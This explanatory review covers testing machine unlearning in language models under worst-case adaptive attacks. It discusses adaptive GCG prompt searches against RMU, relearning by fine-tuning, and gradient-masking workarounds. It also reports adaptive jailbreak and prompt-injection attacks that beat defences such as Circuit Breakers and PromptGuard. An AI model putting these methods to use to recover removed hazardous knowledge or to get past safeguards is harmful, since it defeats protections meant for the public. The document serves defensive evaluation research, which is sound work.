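# Adaptive attacks and worst-case standards for evaluating machine unlearning

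## What is unlearning, and what does it mean to attack it?

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that it no longer holds chosen data, facts or capabilities, without retraining it from scratch. The idea dates from 2015 and was first developed mainly for classifiers. Recent work has concentrated on large language models, which learn from large collections of text to predict the next word or word fragment (a token). Training spreads what a model learns across billions of numerical weights, so the model has no separate entry for a person or book that someone could delete.

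The original motive for unlearning was privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation and California's Consumer Privacy Act let people ask for their personal data to be deleted. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that deleting a record from a database is not enough when a model may have memorised it. Copyright raises a similar problem, since a model can reproduce passages from books it was trained on. More recently, researchers have wanted to remove hazardous knowledge, meaning information that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

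How thoroughly a model must forget depends on which of these motives applies. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) judge that for copyrighted text it is usually enough that the model stops producing the passage under ordinary use. For hazardous knowledge they require true forgetting, defined as equivalence to a model retrained without the material, and they find that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves it. Barez and colleagues add a difficulty specific to hazardous knowledge. A personal record is an identifiable item, but a model may rebuild a dangerous capability from harmless knowledge that nobody removed.

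Developers already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the refusal. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* that unlearning is safer in this respect, because a jailbroken model cannot reveal knowledge it lacks. Since this claim is about what happens under attack, a test must include attacks to support it.

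The cleanest way to remove the influence of unwanted data from a model is to retrain it without that data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this the best approach in principle but often intractable in practice, because it requires repeating the entire original training. Unlearning methods aim to produce roughly the same model with far less computation. A retrained model is still useful as a reference for judging the result.

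### The data and the benchmarks

An unlearning task involves two datasets. The forget set $D_F$ contains the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set $D_R$ contains data on which the model must keep performing well. In the textbook case, the two sets partition the original training data, and the goal is a model that behaves as if it had been trained on $D_R$ alone.

The split between forget and retain data is looser for hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues used research papers related to the benchmark questions as their biology forget set, but left out the questions themselves, because they wanted the removal to generalize from samples to a whole domain. For the retain set, they tried texts close to the forbidden subject, but found that these restored some of the knowledge being removed, so they used general Wikipedia text instead.

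Three benchmarks come up often. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) measures knowledge related to hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25%. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) consists of 200 profiles of invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs each, and some of the profiles serve as the forget set. A model can only have learned about these invented people from this data. *MUSE* (2024) scores unlearned models in six ways, partly with questions drawn from texts such as news articles.

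### Three ways to unlearn

The unlearning methods most relevant to what follows all use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of new data. They differ in their loss, the quantity that training reduces.

Gradient ascent is the simplest. Ordinary training raises the probability that the model assigns to the text in front of it, and gradient ascent runs the same procedure backwards on the forget set. If $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the loss is

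$$\mathcal{L}_{GA}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

This loss has no lower bound. Pushing an answer's probability from 0.1 down to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, and pushing it from 0.0001 to 0.00001 lowers the loss by another 2.3, even though the answer was already very unlikely. Training therefore keeps damaging the model long after it has forgotten the answer. Zhang and colleagues called this outcome catastrophic collapse, in which general ability drops quickly towards zero and the output turns to gibberish. When they tried to erase 1% of the TOFU authors this way, forgetting was best at the sixth training step and then got sharply worse.

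Negative preference optimization (NPO), their remedy, borrows from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. NPO drops the better answer and keeps the forget-set answer as the worse one. With $\pi_{ref}$ for the model before unlearning, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{NPO}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

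The added 1 puts a floor under the loss, at zero. It also makes each example count for less as the model forgets it. The gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

$$W=\frac{2\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_{ref}^\beta},$$

which equals 1 at the start. With $\beta=1$, once the answer has fallen to a hundredth of its original probability, the weight is about 0.02 and the push has almost stopped. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero the method turns back into gradient ascent. In practice researchers usually add a retain loss, ordinary training on the retain set, to protect general ability. In that form NPO was the only method Zhang and colleagues tested that could erase 10% of the TOFU authors, keep most of the model's utility and still pass the benchmark's statistical comparison with a retrained model. They left adversarial prompts to future work.

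RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside WMDP, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it processes text. Before training starts, the developer draws a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ and keeps it fixed. At one chosen layer the forget loss pulls the activation of every forget-set token towards a scaled-up copy of that direction:

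$$\mathcal{L}_{forget}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\left\|M_{new}(t)-c\,\mathbf{u}\right\|^2\right].$$

Here $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text, $M_{new}(t)$ is the activation at token $t$, and $c$ is the scaling factor. A retain loss of the same form keeps the activations on harmless text close to those of the original model. Training minimises $\mathcal{L}_{forget}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{retain}$, where $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses. Only three neighbouring layers change. On dangerous topics, the later layers then receive activations they cannot process. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Huu-Tien, Pham and colleagues, 2024) traces the effect to lower confidence in each token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers.

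All three losses define how the model should behave on the forget set as written, but none accounts for an attacker who rephrases a question or trains the model further.

Further training also requires less hardware than it once did. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices instead. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-8 change is the product of two thin matrices with about 65,000 entries in total, compared with nearly 17 million in the original. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. A developer can use it to unlearn on modest hardware, and someone who has obtained the model's weights can just as easily use it to try to reverse the unlearning.

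### Average case and worst case

The usual test of unlearning asks the model the benchmark questions in their ordinary form and reports its mean accuracy, along with its mean accuracy on a general test such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Li and colleagues used this test to report that RMU lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology part of WMDP, while its MMLU accuracy fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Accuracy on the hazardous questions thus fell most of the way to the level of random guessing. The format is still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) measures forgetting by question accuracy on WMDP and utility by average accuracy on MMLU, and uses both measures to compare its own method with NPO and RMU.

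This is an average-case test, which gives a fair estimate of what an ordinary user will get from the model. An attacker, however, does not choose a method of questioning at random. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) propose a criterion that fits the attacker better. They argue that, for safety purposes, unlearning has failed if "at least one way" exists to recover significant accuracy, either without changing the weights or by retraining the model on data with little or no bearing on the target knowledge. The retraining data is restricted because training on the missing facts may simply teach them afresh, so even a model that never held them would score highly.

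The criterion becomes a number if the tester takes the highest score that any permitted attack reaches:

$$R_B(M)=\max_{a\in A,\ \mathrm{cost}(a)\le B}\ \mathrm{score}(a(M))\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{utility}(a(M))\ge u.$$

This is the worst-case recovered score. $M$ is the unlearned model. $A$ is the set of attacks that the threat model allows, where the threat model specifies the attacker's goal, access, knowledge and resources. $B$ is the attack budget, a limit on compute, data, queries and tuning runs. $a(M)$ is the model after the attack, whether the attack changed its weights or only its inputs. The score is mean accuracy over questions about the removed knowledge, and the maximum is taken over attacks.

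The utility constraint $u$ rules out attacks that leave behind a broken model. The defence needs a similar constraint, because a model can, in a sense, forget very well and still be useless. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "I don't know" to everything.

A hypothetical example shows how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ. Suppose a model scored 64% on a four-option test before unlearning, and a tester then runs three attacks on the unlearned version. All three stay within budget and leave the model's general ability intact.

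| | Score on the removed knowledge | Share of the gap between guessing (25%) and the original (64%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 27% | 5% |
| Attack 2 | 31% | 15% |
| Attack 3 | 58% | 85% |
| Mean of the three | 39% | 35% |
| Maximum of the three | 58% | 85% |

A reader who sees only the mean would conclude that most of the knowledge is gone, even though the third attack recovers nearly all of it. A tester can also easily lower the mean, even by accident, by adding weak attacks. If the tester adds seven more that score 27% each, the mean over all ten drops to about 31%, though the model is exactly as vulnerable as before. The maximum stays at 58%, because extra attacks can raise it but never lower it.

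### Why a failed attack proves little

Nobody can compute $R_B(M)$ directly, because the set of allowed attacks takes in everything an attacker could devise within the budget, including methods that no one has yet thought of. A tester runs some finite selection $T$ of them, and the best result in a selection cannot exceed the best result overall:

$$\max_{a\in T}\ \mathrm{score}(a(M))\ \le\ R_B(M).$$

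Each attack therefore gives a lower bound on the worst case. A high result shows that the claim of removal is false for that threat model, but a low result does not show that the claim is true, because another attack might recover more. If the tester in the example had not thought of the third attack, the report would have given 31%, which is accurate for the attacks that were run but lower than the worst case.

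(The inequality holds for true scores. Measured ones carry sampling error, about 1.3 percentage points on the 1,273 biology questions of WMDP when accuracy is near 30%, and a tester who keeps the luckiest of a hundred runs will overstate the recovery a little. Scoring the chosen attack on fresh questions takes care of that.)

An upper bound would need an argument that covers all the allowed attacks at once. Some unlearning methods have mathematical guarantees, but Zhang and colleagues note that the ones they cite require the Hessian of the loss, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. Computing it is infeasible for a model with billions of weights. Testers of language models therefore have only lower bounds, and how useful those are depends on how hard the testers tried to raise them.

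The tests of RMU show how this goes wrong. Li and colleagues went beyond ordinary questions by training simple classifiers, known as linear probes, to read the answers off the model's internal activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. They also tried GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model produce a chosen answer when added to the prompt. On the original Yi-34B, a larger open model, GCG extracted the answers to two test prompts in fewer than 50 steps. On the unlearned version, it was still producing gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours of computing. Li and colleagues took this as a sign of resilience, and Huu-Tien and colleagues also described RMU models as robust to jailbreaks. Łucki and colleagues then modified GCG to suit unlearned models, and it recovered substantial accuracy. The earlier control run on the original model had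 shown that GCG worked there, but it could not show that GCG suited a model with deliberately scrambled activations.

### Strong, new and adaptive attacks

Łucki and colleagues kept the size and basic idea of the GCG attack but changed where it adds text, which required knowing how RMU works. The original run was strong by any ordinary measure, using fifty times as many steps as the attack had needed on the unprotected model. But it searched for text to append after the question, and by then RMU had already disrupted the model's processing of the question. The modified version searches for text to put before the question, so that the model does not detect the hazardous topic.

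An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned with knowledge of the particular defence it faces. A strong attack, meaning one with a large budget or a record of success against other targets, is not necessarily adaptive, and more strength does not help if the attack searches in the wrong place. A new attack is not necessarily adaptive either, since a jailbreak published last week may have nothing to do with how a given model was unlearned. An old technique becomes adaptive once a tester refits it to the defence. Adaptive attacks can also need few resources. Łucki and colleagues describe one that consists of fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the removed knowledge.

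Off-the-shelf attacks can also succeed. Łucki and colleagues cite concurrent work by Che and colleagues, who ran a series of them against eight techniques for removing capabilities, including RMU, and found all eight susceptible to varying degrees. Adaptation matters only when an attack fails, because the tester then has to ask whether the knowledge is gone or the attack was poorly suited to the defence. Whether an attack is adaptive depends on the defence it is used against. An attack derived from RMU's loss is adaptive against RMU but off-the-shelf against a method built on other principles. If it fails against that method unchanged, the failure proves as little as that of the first GCG run.

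## What does the history of broken adversarial defences teach?

The failed GCG run against RMU repeated a mistake that researchers on image classifiers had already made many times. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. An altered picture of a truck can look unchanged to a person while the model labels it a frog. Researchers have proposed many defences, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for testing them, notes that the evaluations of most soon turned out to be incorrect or incomplete.

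Suppose an image $x$ has the correct label $y$, and $L$ is the model's loss, which is high when the model gets the label wrong. The attacker looks for an altered image $x'$ that solves

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x',y).$$

The condition under the maximum means that no colour value in the image may change by more than $\epsilon$. A common choice is $\epsilon=8/255$, or eight steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the update

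$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}\left(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(x_i,y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each colour value to raise the loss. Each step moves every value a distance $\alpha$ in that direction, and Proj brings any value beyond the limit back within it. A white-box attacker can compute this gradient because they can read the model's weights. Testers then report the model's accuracy on the altered images, where lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

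### The record from 2017 to 2020

By 2017 many researchers had switched from trying to classify adversarial examples correctly to trying to detect and reject them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than believed even when the attacker did not know about the detector, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack than the original tests had. One detector had caught 99% of simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

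They then designed an attack for each detector. Five of the ten added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. One detector relied on a statistical difference between natural and adversarial images of handwritten digits. The difference came from the border pixels, which are almost always blank in natural digit images but which existing attacks happened to alter. The difference disappeared on colour photographs.

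Carlini and Wagner's hardest case was a detector that switches off random parts of the network and rejects an image if the predictions vary. It still caught 60% of the adversarial images from the first attack they fitted to it. They traced the problem to their loss function, whose values varied too widely for gradient descent to work. After they rewrote it, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did force them to make changes about five times larger on colour photographs, though the changes were still invisible. They called the detector the only defence of the ten that was not completely broken. If they had stopped at the first attack, they would have reported that the defence worked, and they could truthfully have called their attack adaptive.

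A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, identified gradient masking as a common reason why attacks fail. A defence that masks gradients leaves the attacker without a useful one. The model still makes mistakes on nearby images, but PGD can no longer find them. They examined nine defences that had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some used operations with no usable derivative, some added randomness, and some chained together so many computations that the gradient became vanishingly small or extremely large. Athalye and colleagues developed a way around each problem and broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

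The remedy for a missing derivative is simple. Suppose a defence cleans an image with a step $g$ that has no derivative and then passes it to an ordinary classifier $f$. The cleaned image resembles the original, so $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can treat the derivative of $g$ as 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

The attack runs the real cleaning step when computing the prediction but ignores that step when computing the gradient. This makes each gradient slightly wrong, but still good enough for the attack to work over many iterations.

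Masking often leaves signs in a defence's own published results. The paper introducing the thermometer encoding defence reported 80% accuracy against its white-box attack, but 67% against adversarial examples copied over from a different model. An attacker who can read the weights should never do worse than one who cannot, so the white-box attack must have been faulty. Athalye and colleagues designed an attack for this defence that brought accuracy down to 30%.

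The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training, in which developers generate adversarial examples and train the model to classify them correctly. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy at about $\epsilon=8/255$, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but adds that it scales poorly to larger models, reduces accuracy on unaltered inputs and does not protect against other kinds of alteration. Some newer defences come with proofs, but the proofs typically exclude even some changes too small for people to see.

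Testing practice improved after this. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They attacked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one. Three of the thirteen papers had no explicit adaptive analysis. Most of the others did, but their analysis was not enough. A common fault was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Some of the thirteen defences kept part of their robustness. The accuracy of one fell from 55% to 37%, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that a better attack would lower it much further.

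### One broken defence, step by step

The k-winners-take-all defence, one of the thirteen, masks gradients on purpose. Each layer of an ordinary network passes on all its positive activations, but here each layer keeps only its largest activations (the top 10% in the version Tramèr and colleagues attacked) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are largest, so the output changes abruptly and unpredictably. Its developers reported 13.1% accuracy under attack at $\epsilon=8/255$ for a normally trained network and 50.0% for one that also had adversarial training.

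Their tests used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network. Tramèr and colleagues began by running PGD for 400 steps. The loss swung up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss along a line leading away from an image and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps. The gradient describes only the stretch where the attacker is, not what lies past the next jump.

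A staircase function, which rounds a number down to the nearest integer, has the same property. Its slope at 3.5 is zero, so an attacker who follows the slope there will never move. But the function rises from $-2$ at $-1.5$ to 8 at 8.5, a rise of 10 over a distance of 10, so its average slope between those points is 1. An attacker who measures the slope over this longer distance can still tell which way is up.

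At each step, the adapted attack draws 20,000 random perturbations roughly $\epsilon$ in size, uses them to estimate the average slope around the current image, and moves in that direction. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack needed far more computation than the original tests had used, but plain PGD still worked only by chance when given ten times as many steps.

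Adding k-winners-take-all also removed robustness that the network would have had without it. Tramèr and colleagues note that a network of this design keeps over 40% accuracy under attack with adversarial training alone, so the published figure of 50.0% made the defence look like a small gain. They suggest that, in such cases, the model does not learn to avoid its mistakes because the attack used in adversarial training cannot find them.

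### The same pattern outside image classification

The closest precedent for unlearning comes from research on word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. Embeddings pick up stereotypes from the text they learn from, and researchers had proposed ways to remove gender bias from them. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two of these methods and found that both greatly reduced the bias as their developers had defined it, but that much of the bias information could still be recovered from the distances between supposedly neutral words. For example, "nurse" might end up equally far from "he" and "she" but stay close to other jobs that people associate with women.

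Defences can also fail against attacks that take little effort. Several tools, with millions of downloads between them, add faint perturbations to artists' online images to stop image generators from learning to copy the artists' style. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, got past these tools with off-the-shelf steps such as upscaling the image, and confirmed the result in a user study. Artists, like developers who release the weights of an unlearned model, also have to act before attackers do and cannot add better protection to copies that other people have already downloaded.

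The largest recent test concerns language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, which has since appeared at the USENIX Security conference, tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as an email, that diverts it from what its user asked for. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They used four kinds of search for a prompt that would get through:

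- Gradient search adapts the methods used on images to text.
- Reinforcement learning trains a second language model to write attack prompts, rewarding it when they work.
- Evolutionary search keeps the most successful prompts and has a language model write variations on them. (The paper's abstract calls this random search.)
- Human search took the form of an online competition with over 500 participants.

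For each defence, the team chose the automated method they thought most likely to work, and checked by hand that the successes were real and not scoring errors.

| Type of defence | Success rate of the adapted attack |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | 100% for Circuit Breakers; every case tried for StruQ; 96% for MetaSecAlign |
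| A separate detector | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know | 95% for MELON; for Data Sentinel, over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task |

The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. For example, on a fixed set of existing attacks, MetaSecAlign let through 2%, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as little as 1%. The percentages in the table come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences.

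The new attacks in these comparisons were both better fitted to the defences and much more heavily optimised than the old ones. The results for MELON help to separate the two effects. MELON runs the model twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. An evolutionary search with no knowledge of this mechanism succeeded 76% of the time, and one with full knowledge of the paper and code succeeded 95%. Heavy optimisation therefore accounted for most of the attack's success in this case, though knowledge of the defence cut the failure rate from 24% to 5%.

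People did better than the automated searches. On a selected set of scenarios, the competitors collectively succeeded in every one, while the evolutionary search succeeded in 69%. This result pools the efforts of hundreds of people, so it does not measure how good one expert is. Gradient search, the strongest tool against image classifiers, was unreliable on text, where a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect. Nasr and colleagues conclude that adaptive testing of language-model defences is now worse than testing of image defences was a decade ago, because most authors reuse old attack prompts or run generic attacks on small budgets.

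### Does the argument carry over to unlearning?

Nasr and colleagues list unlearning among the fields where the same thing keeps happening. As an argument from analogy, the case against taking unlearning results at face value has three premises:

1. In neighbouring fields, defences that passed their authors' tests usually failed when someone else attacked them properly.
2. They failed because the authors had treated the failure of an unsuitable or badly run attack as evidence of security.
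3. Claims of unlearning rest on the same kind of evidence.

The conclusion is that such a claim deserves little confidence until people have made a serious attempt to refute it and failed.

The first premise is strongly supported for image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues examined every defence at one conference that met their stated criteria, so their count of seven out of nine does not come from picking easy targets. Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, and say they did not select among them by result. The other fields have no comparable count. Researchers who fail to break a defence also have less to publish, so the literature probably overstates how often attacks succeed.

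The second premise is well documented too, but it covers two faults. One is an attack that does not suit the defence, as with k-winners-take-all. The other is a suitable attack run carelessly. Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy of one group of jointly trained networks from 48% to 26% just by tripling the step size of the standard attack, and to 10% by also running it for 250 steps. They needed repeated runs and a different kind of attack only to lower it from 10% to zero. Correcting some weak results in unlearning may likewise take only a standard attack with better settings.

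The third premise clearly holds for the first GCG test of RMU. But unlearning differs from image classification in ways that affect how well the analogy applies.

One difference is that unlearning research has no agreed limit on what the attacker may do to the input. Once image researchers fix $\epsilon$, two teams can test the same claim, and a proof can cover every permitted image. Someone questioning a language model can rephrase, translate or add pages of other text, and no accepted measure of distance separates fair prompts from unfair ones. For example, a prompt that contains the answer would raise the score of any model, even one that had never seen the data. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that security research on language models now studies problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the older ones. They point out that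 even the "toy" problem of small, bounded changes to an image remains largely unsolved. In unlearning, the worst case has no definite value until the tester specifies the permitted attacks, and two careful testers may specify them differently.

Attackers on unlearned models may also be able to change the weights. In the studies of image classifiers described above, even the best-informed attacker could only read the weights and change the input. Those studies therefore give no direct evidence about tampering, and they probably make the defender's position look better than it is, because unlearning methods must withstand tampering as well. The difficulty that Nasr and colleagues had with gradients on text does not apply to fine-tuning, because weights vary continuously and gradient methods work well on them.

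The third difference, in the goal, partly favours the defender. An image classifier has to give the right answer on every permitted version of an image, and nobody has built one that does this reliably at useful sizes of perturbation. Unlearning aims to produce a model that lacks particular knowledge, which is certainly possible, because a model that never saw the data lacks it. The failures of image defences are therefore a poor reason to think that unlearning cannot work, but a better reason to doubt that a small change to a finished model has removed knowledge when the evidence is a few failed attacks. Gonen and Goldberg's result supports this doubt more directly because it concerns removing information, though it covers only two methods and much simpler models.

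The difference in goals also changes what counts as a successful attack. One misclassified image shows that a classifier has a weakness at that point, and anyone can check it. One correct answer to a four-option question is very little evidence that a model kept the knowledge, since it may be a guess. Even a high score over many questions may be misleading if the attack taught the model the missing facts. Because of this problem, which image researchers did not have, testers of unlearning need a comparison with a model that never had the knowledge.

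### Which lessons survive

The rate at which defences were broken in 2018, seven out of nine, cannot be used to estimate how many unlearning methods would break, because the attackers, the targets and the definition of success are all different. Much of what the image researchers learned about diagnosing a failed attack still applies, though some of their checks need changing.

Athalye and colleagues recommended removing the limit on how much the attacker can change the image, then checking that the attack always succeeds. Enough change will make any classifier fail, so an attack that still falls short must be faulty. They were also suspicious of attacks that did not improve when the limit was raised. Neither check works the same way for unlearning. If the knowledge is gone, more searching will not find it, so the score should stay flat. A sharp rise in the score under an unlimited attack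 may only mean that the attacker has taught the model the answers.

Testers can still check an attack by comparing it with simpler ones, even if they do not know how much knowledge is left in the model. Someone who can read and change a model's weights can also type questions into it, so a white-box search should recover at least as much as simple rephrasing does. If it recovers less, the search is faulty and its low score is not evidence that the knowledge is gone. The same applies if random prompts recover more than optimised ones.

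Tramèr and colleagues also found that their successful attacks were consistently simpler than those in the defences' original evaluations. One of those evaluations used an attack that combined four goals in a single loss function, and some of the goals probably had no effect on the search. A tester can usually find out why a simple attack failed, but the failure of a complicated one has too many possible explanations. The same reasoning applies to unlearning, because it concerns the tester's ability to find mistakes and doesn't depend on working with images.

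They also warn against using their attacks as templates, and give the reason as an informal theorem: for any given attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. Even AutoAttack, a respected automated set of attacks on image classifiers, only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely. In unlearning, a developer who knows which attacks a tester will run can train a model to withstand them while the knowledge stays in the weights.

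## Who is the attacker, and what can they reach?

People who might recover unlearned knowledge range from a customer typing questions into a chatbot to someone with a copy of the weights. Security researchers usually sort attackers by access. In Shankar and colleagues' terms, a black-box attacker can only send prompts and read outputs, a white-box attacker has the weights, gradients and activations, and a grey-box attacker has an intermediate level of access. They find that most published tests of language-model unlearning assume black-box access, and they think this understates the threat in most real deployments.

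These labels are too imprecise. For example, papers disagree on how to classify relearning, which means fine-tuning an unlearned model so that the removed knowledge returns. Shankar and colleagues list it as a grey-box attack, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *FIT to Forget* that it often assumes a black-box setting, and *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) includes it under white-box access. It is clearer to list what each attacker wants, has and knows.

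| Attacker | Goal | Access | Knowledge | Realistic setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User with text access | Extract a removed fact, or learn what the developer removed | Sends prompts and reads replies | Perhaps the subject, rarely the forget set | A chatbot customer |
| User who sees token probabilities | Find answers that the model ranks highly but does not write out | As above, plus the probabilities of possible next tokens | As above, plus a list of candidate answers | A programmer whose interface returns probabilities |
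| Customer of a fine-tuning service | Bring the knowledge back by training | Uploads data and questions the resulting model, but never sees the weights | Which data might help | A company customising a hosted model |
| Person who downloads the weights | Restore the knowledge for good, or read it from the activations | Reads and changes everything in the model | Often the method, if the developer published it | Anyone with an open-weight model |
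| Person who also has the original model | Locate what unlearning changed and cancel it | Both sets of weights | Can look for the target by comparing the models | Someone who kept an earlier release |
| Person with part of the forget set | Recover the rest of it | The weights or a fine-tuning service | Samples of the removed material | Someone who owns one book of a removed series |
| Accidental attacker | None | Fine-tunes the model or stores it at lower numerical precision | None needed | A firm training a model on its own documents, or a hobbyist fitting one onto a laptop |

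The difference between seeing text and seeing probabilities is easy to overlook. When Łucki and colleagues scored models on WMDP, they took the most probable of the letters A to D as the answer, to detect knowledge even in a model that refused to reply. A chatbot customer who sees only the refusal cannot do this. Measuring this score for an unlearned model therefore requires more than text access, even before any attack.

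### What recent papers assume

Recent papers give the attacker very different resources:

- In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), the attacker gets text replies to a limited number of queries and has some prompts known to lie outside the forget set. They have neither the forget set nor the details of how the developer unlearned.
- *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), which concerns classifiers, has three attackers. One has the weights and a few samples resembling the training data, another has the weights alone, and the black-box attacker sees only the model's list of probabilities. None has the original model.
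- Xu and colleagues' attacker can fine-tune on retained or unrelated data, or compress the weights, but has no part of the forget set.
- In *Beyond Forgetting*, the attacker has the weights of both the original and the unlearned model, along with some or all of the unlearning data.

A major disagreement is whether the attacker can access the original model. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* argues that a company complying with a deletion request will overwrite the old model immediately, so outsiders cannot compare the two versions. That is plausible for a hosted model, but a developer who has published weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

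Someone who has the original model has little reason to attack the unlearned one, because the original still contains the knowledge. Comparing the two might reveal what somebody asked the developer to delete, which matters for privacy. Otherwise, assuming this level of access is mostly useful for testing, since a tester usually has both models and can compare them to find where unlearning changed the model. Łucki and colleagues assumed access to the original, or to an equivalent model that the attacker makes by fine-tuning the protection away.

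The papers also disagree about whether the attacker can have any of the forget set. Xu and colleagues exclude attackers who do, arguing that such access is unrealistic and defeats the purpose of protecting private data. This makes sense when the attacker is a stranger looking for someone's address. But their benchmark also covers copyrighted and harmful text, and a real forget set of either kind may be easy to get. Anyone can buy a novel, and the biology forget set for WMDP came from research papers.

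Partial access is also realistic for personal data, since a former employee might have kept some of a customer list. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger in which fine-tuning on an accessible part of the forget set restored facts from the held-out part. According to Łucki and colleagues, this worked against RMU and two other methods even when the facts were not directly connected. A threat model should therefore include attackers who have part of the forget set.

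### Access is different from knowledge

A threat model has to specify what the attacker knows separately from what they can access, including whether they know the unlearning method, the target and the test questions. Someone can have a model's weights without knowing what the developer removed, and a chatbot customer may have read the paper that describes the method.

Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*, varied several of these conditions one at a time. They used NPO to make ten unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion weights. Each version had to forget a different target, such as the writer Stephen King. They then searched for a suffix $q$, a string of text that follows the question $x$ and makes the forgotten answer $y$ as likely as possible:

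$$\min_q\ -\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x,q,y_{<i}).$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer. The search uses a model to compute the probability $p$ and a set of question-answer pairs $(x,y)$, and the grid varies both. The model is either the unlearned one or the original. The questions are the test questions themselves, other questions that GPT-4 wrote about the same target, or questions about five other targets.

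| Practice questions | Suffix optimised on the unlearned model | Suffix optimised on the original model |
|---|---|---|
| The test questions | Among the strongest results | Nearly as strong |
| Other questions about the same target | Weaker | Better than with the unlearned model |
| Questions about other targets | Weaker | Nearly the same as with the unlearned model |

Suffixes raised ROUGE-L recall by up to 15.25%. This score measures how much of the correct answer appears, in order, in the model's reply. Even an attacker who did not know the target did better than a fixed set of attack questions, which GPT-4 had made by adding a pretext, such as writing a biography, to each question.

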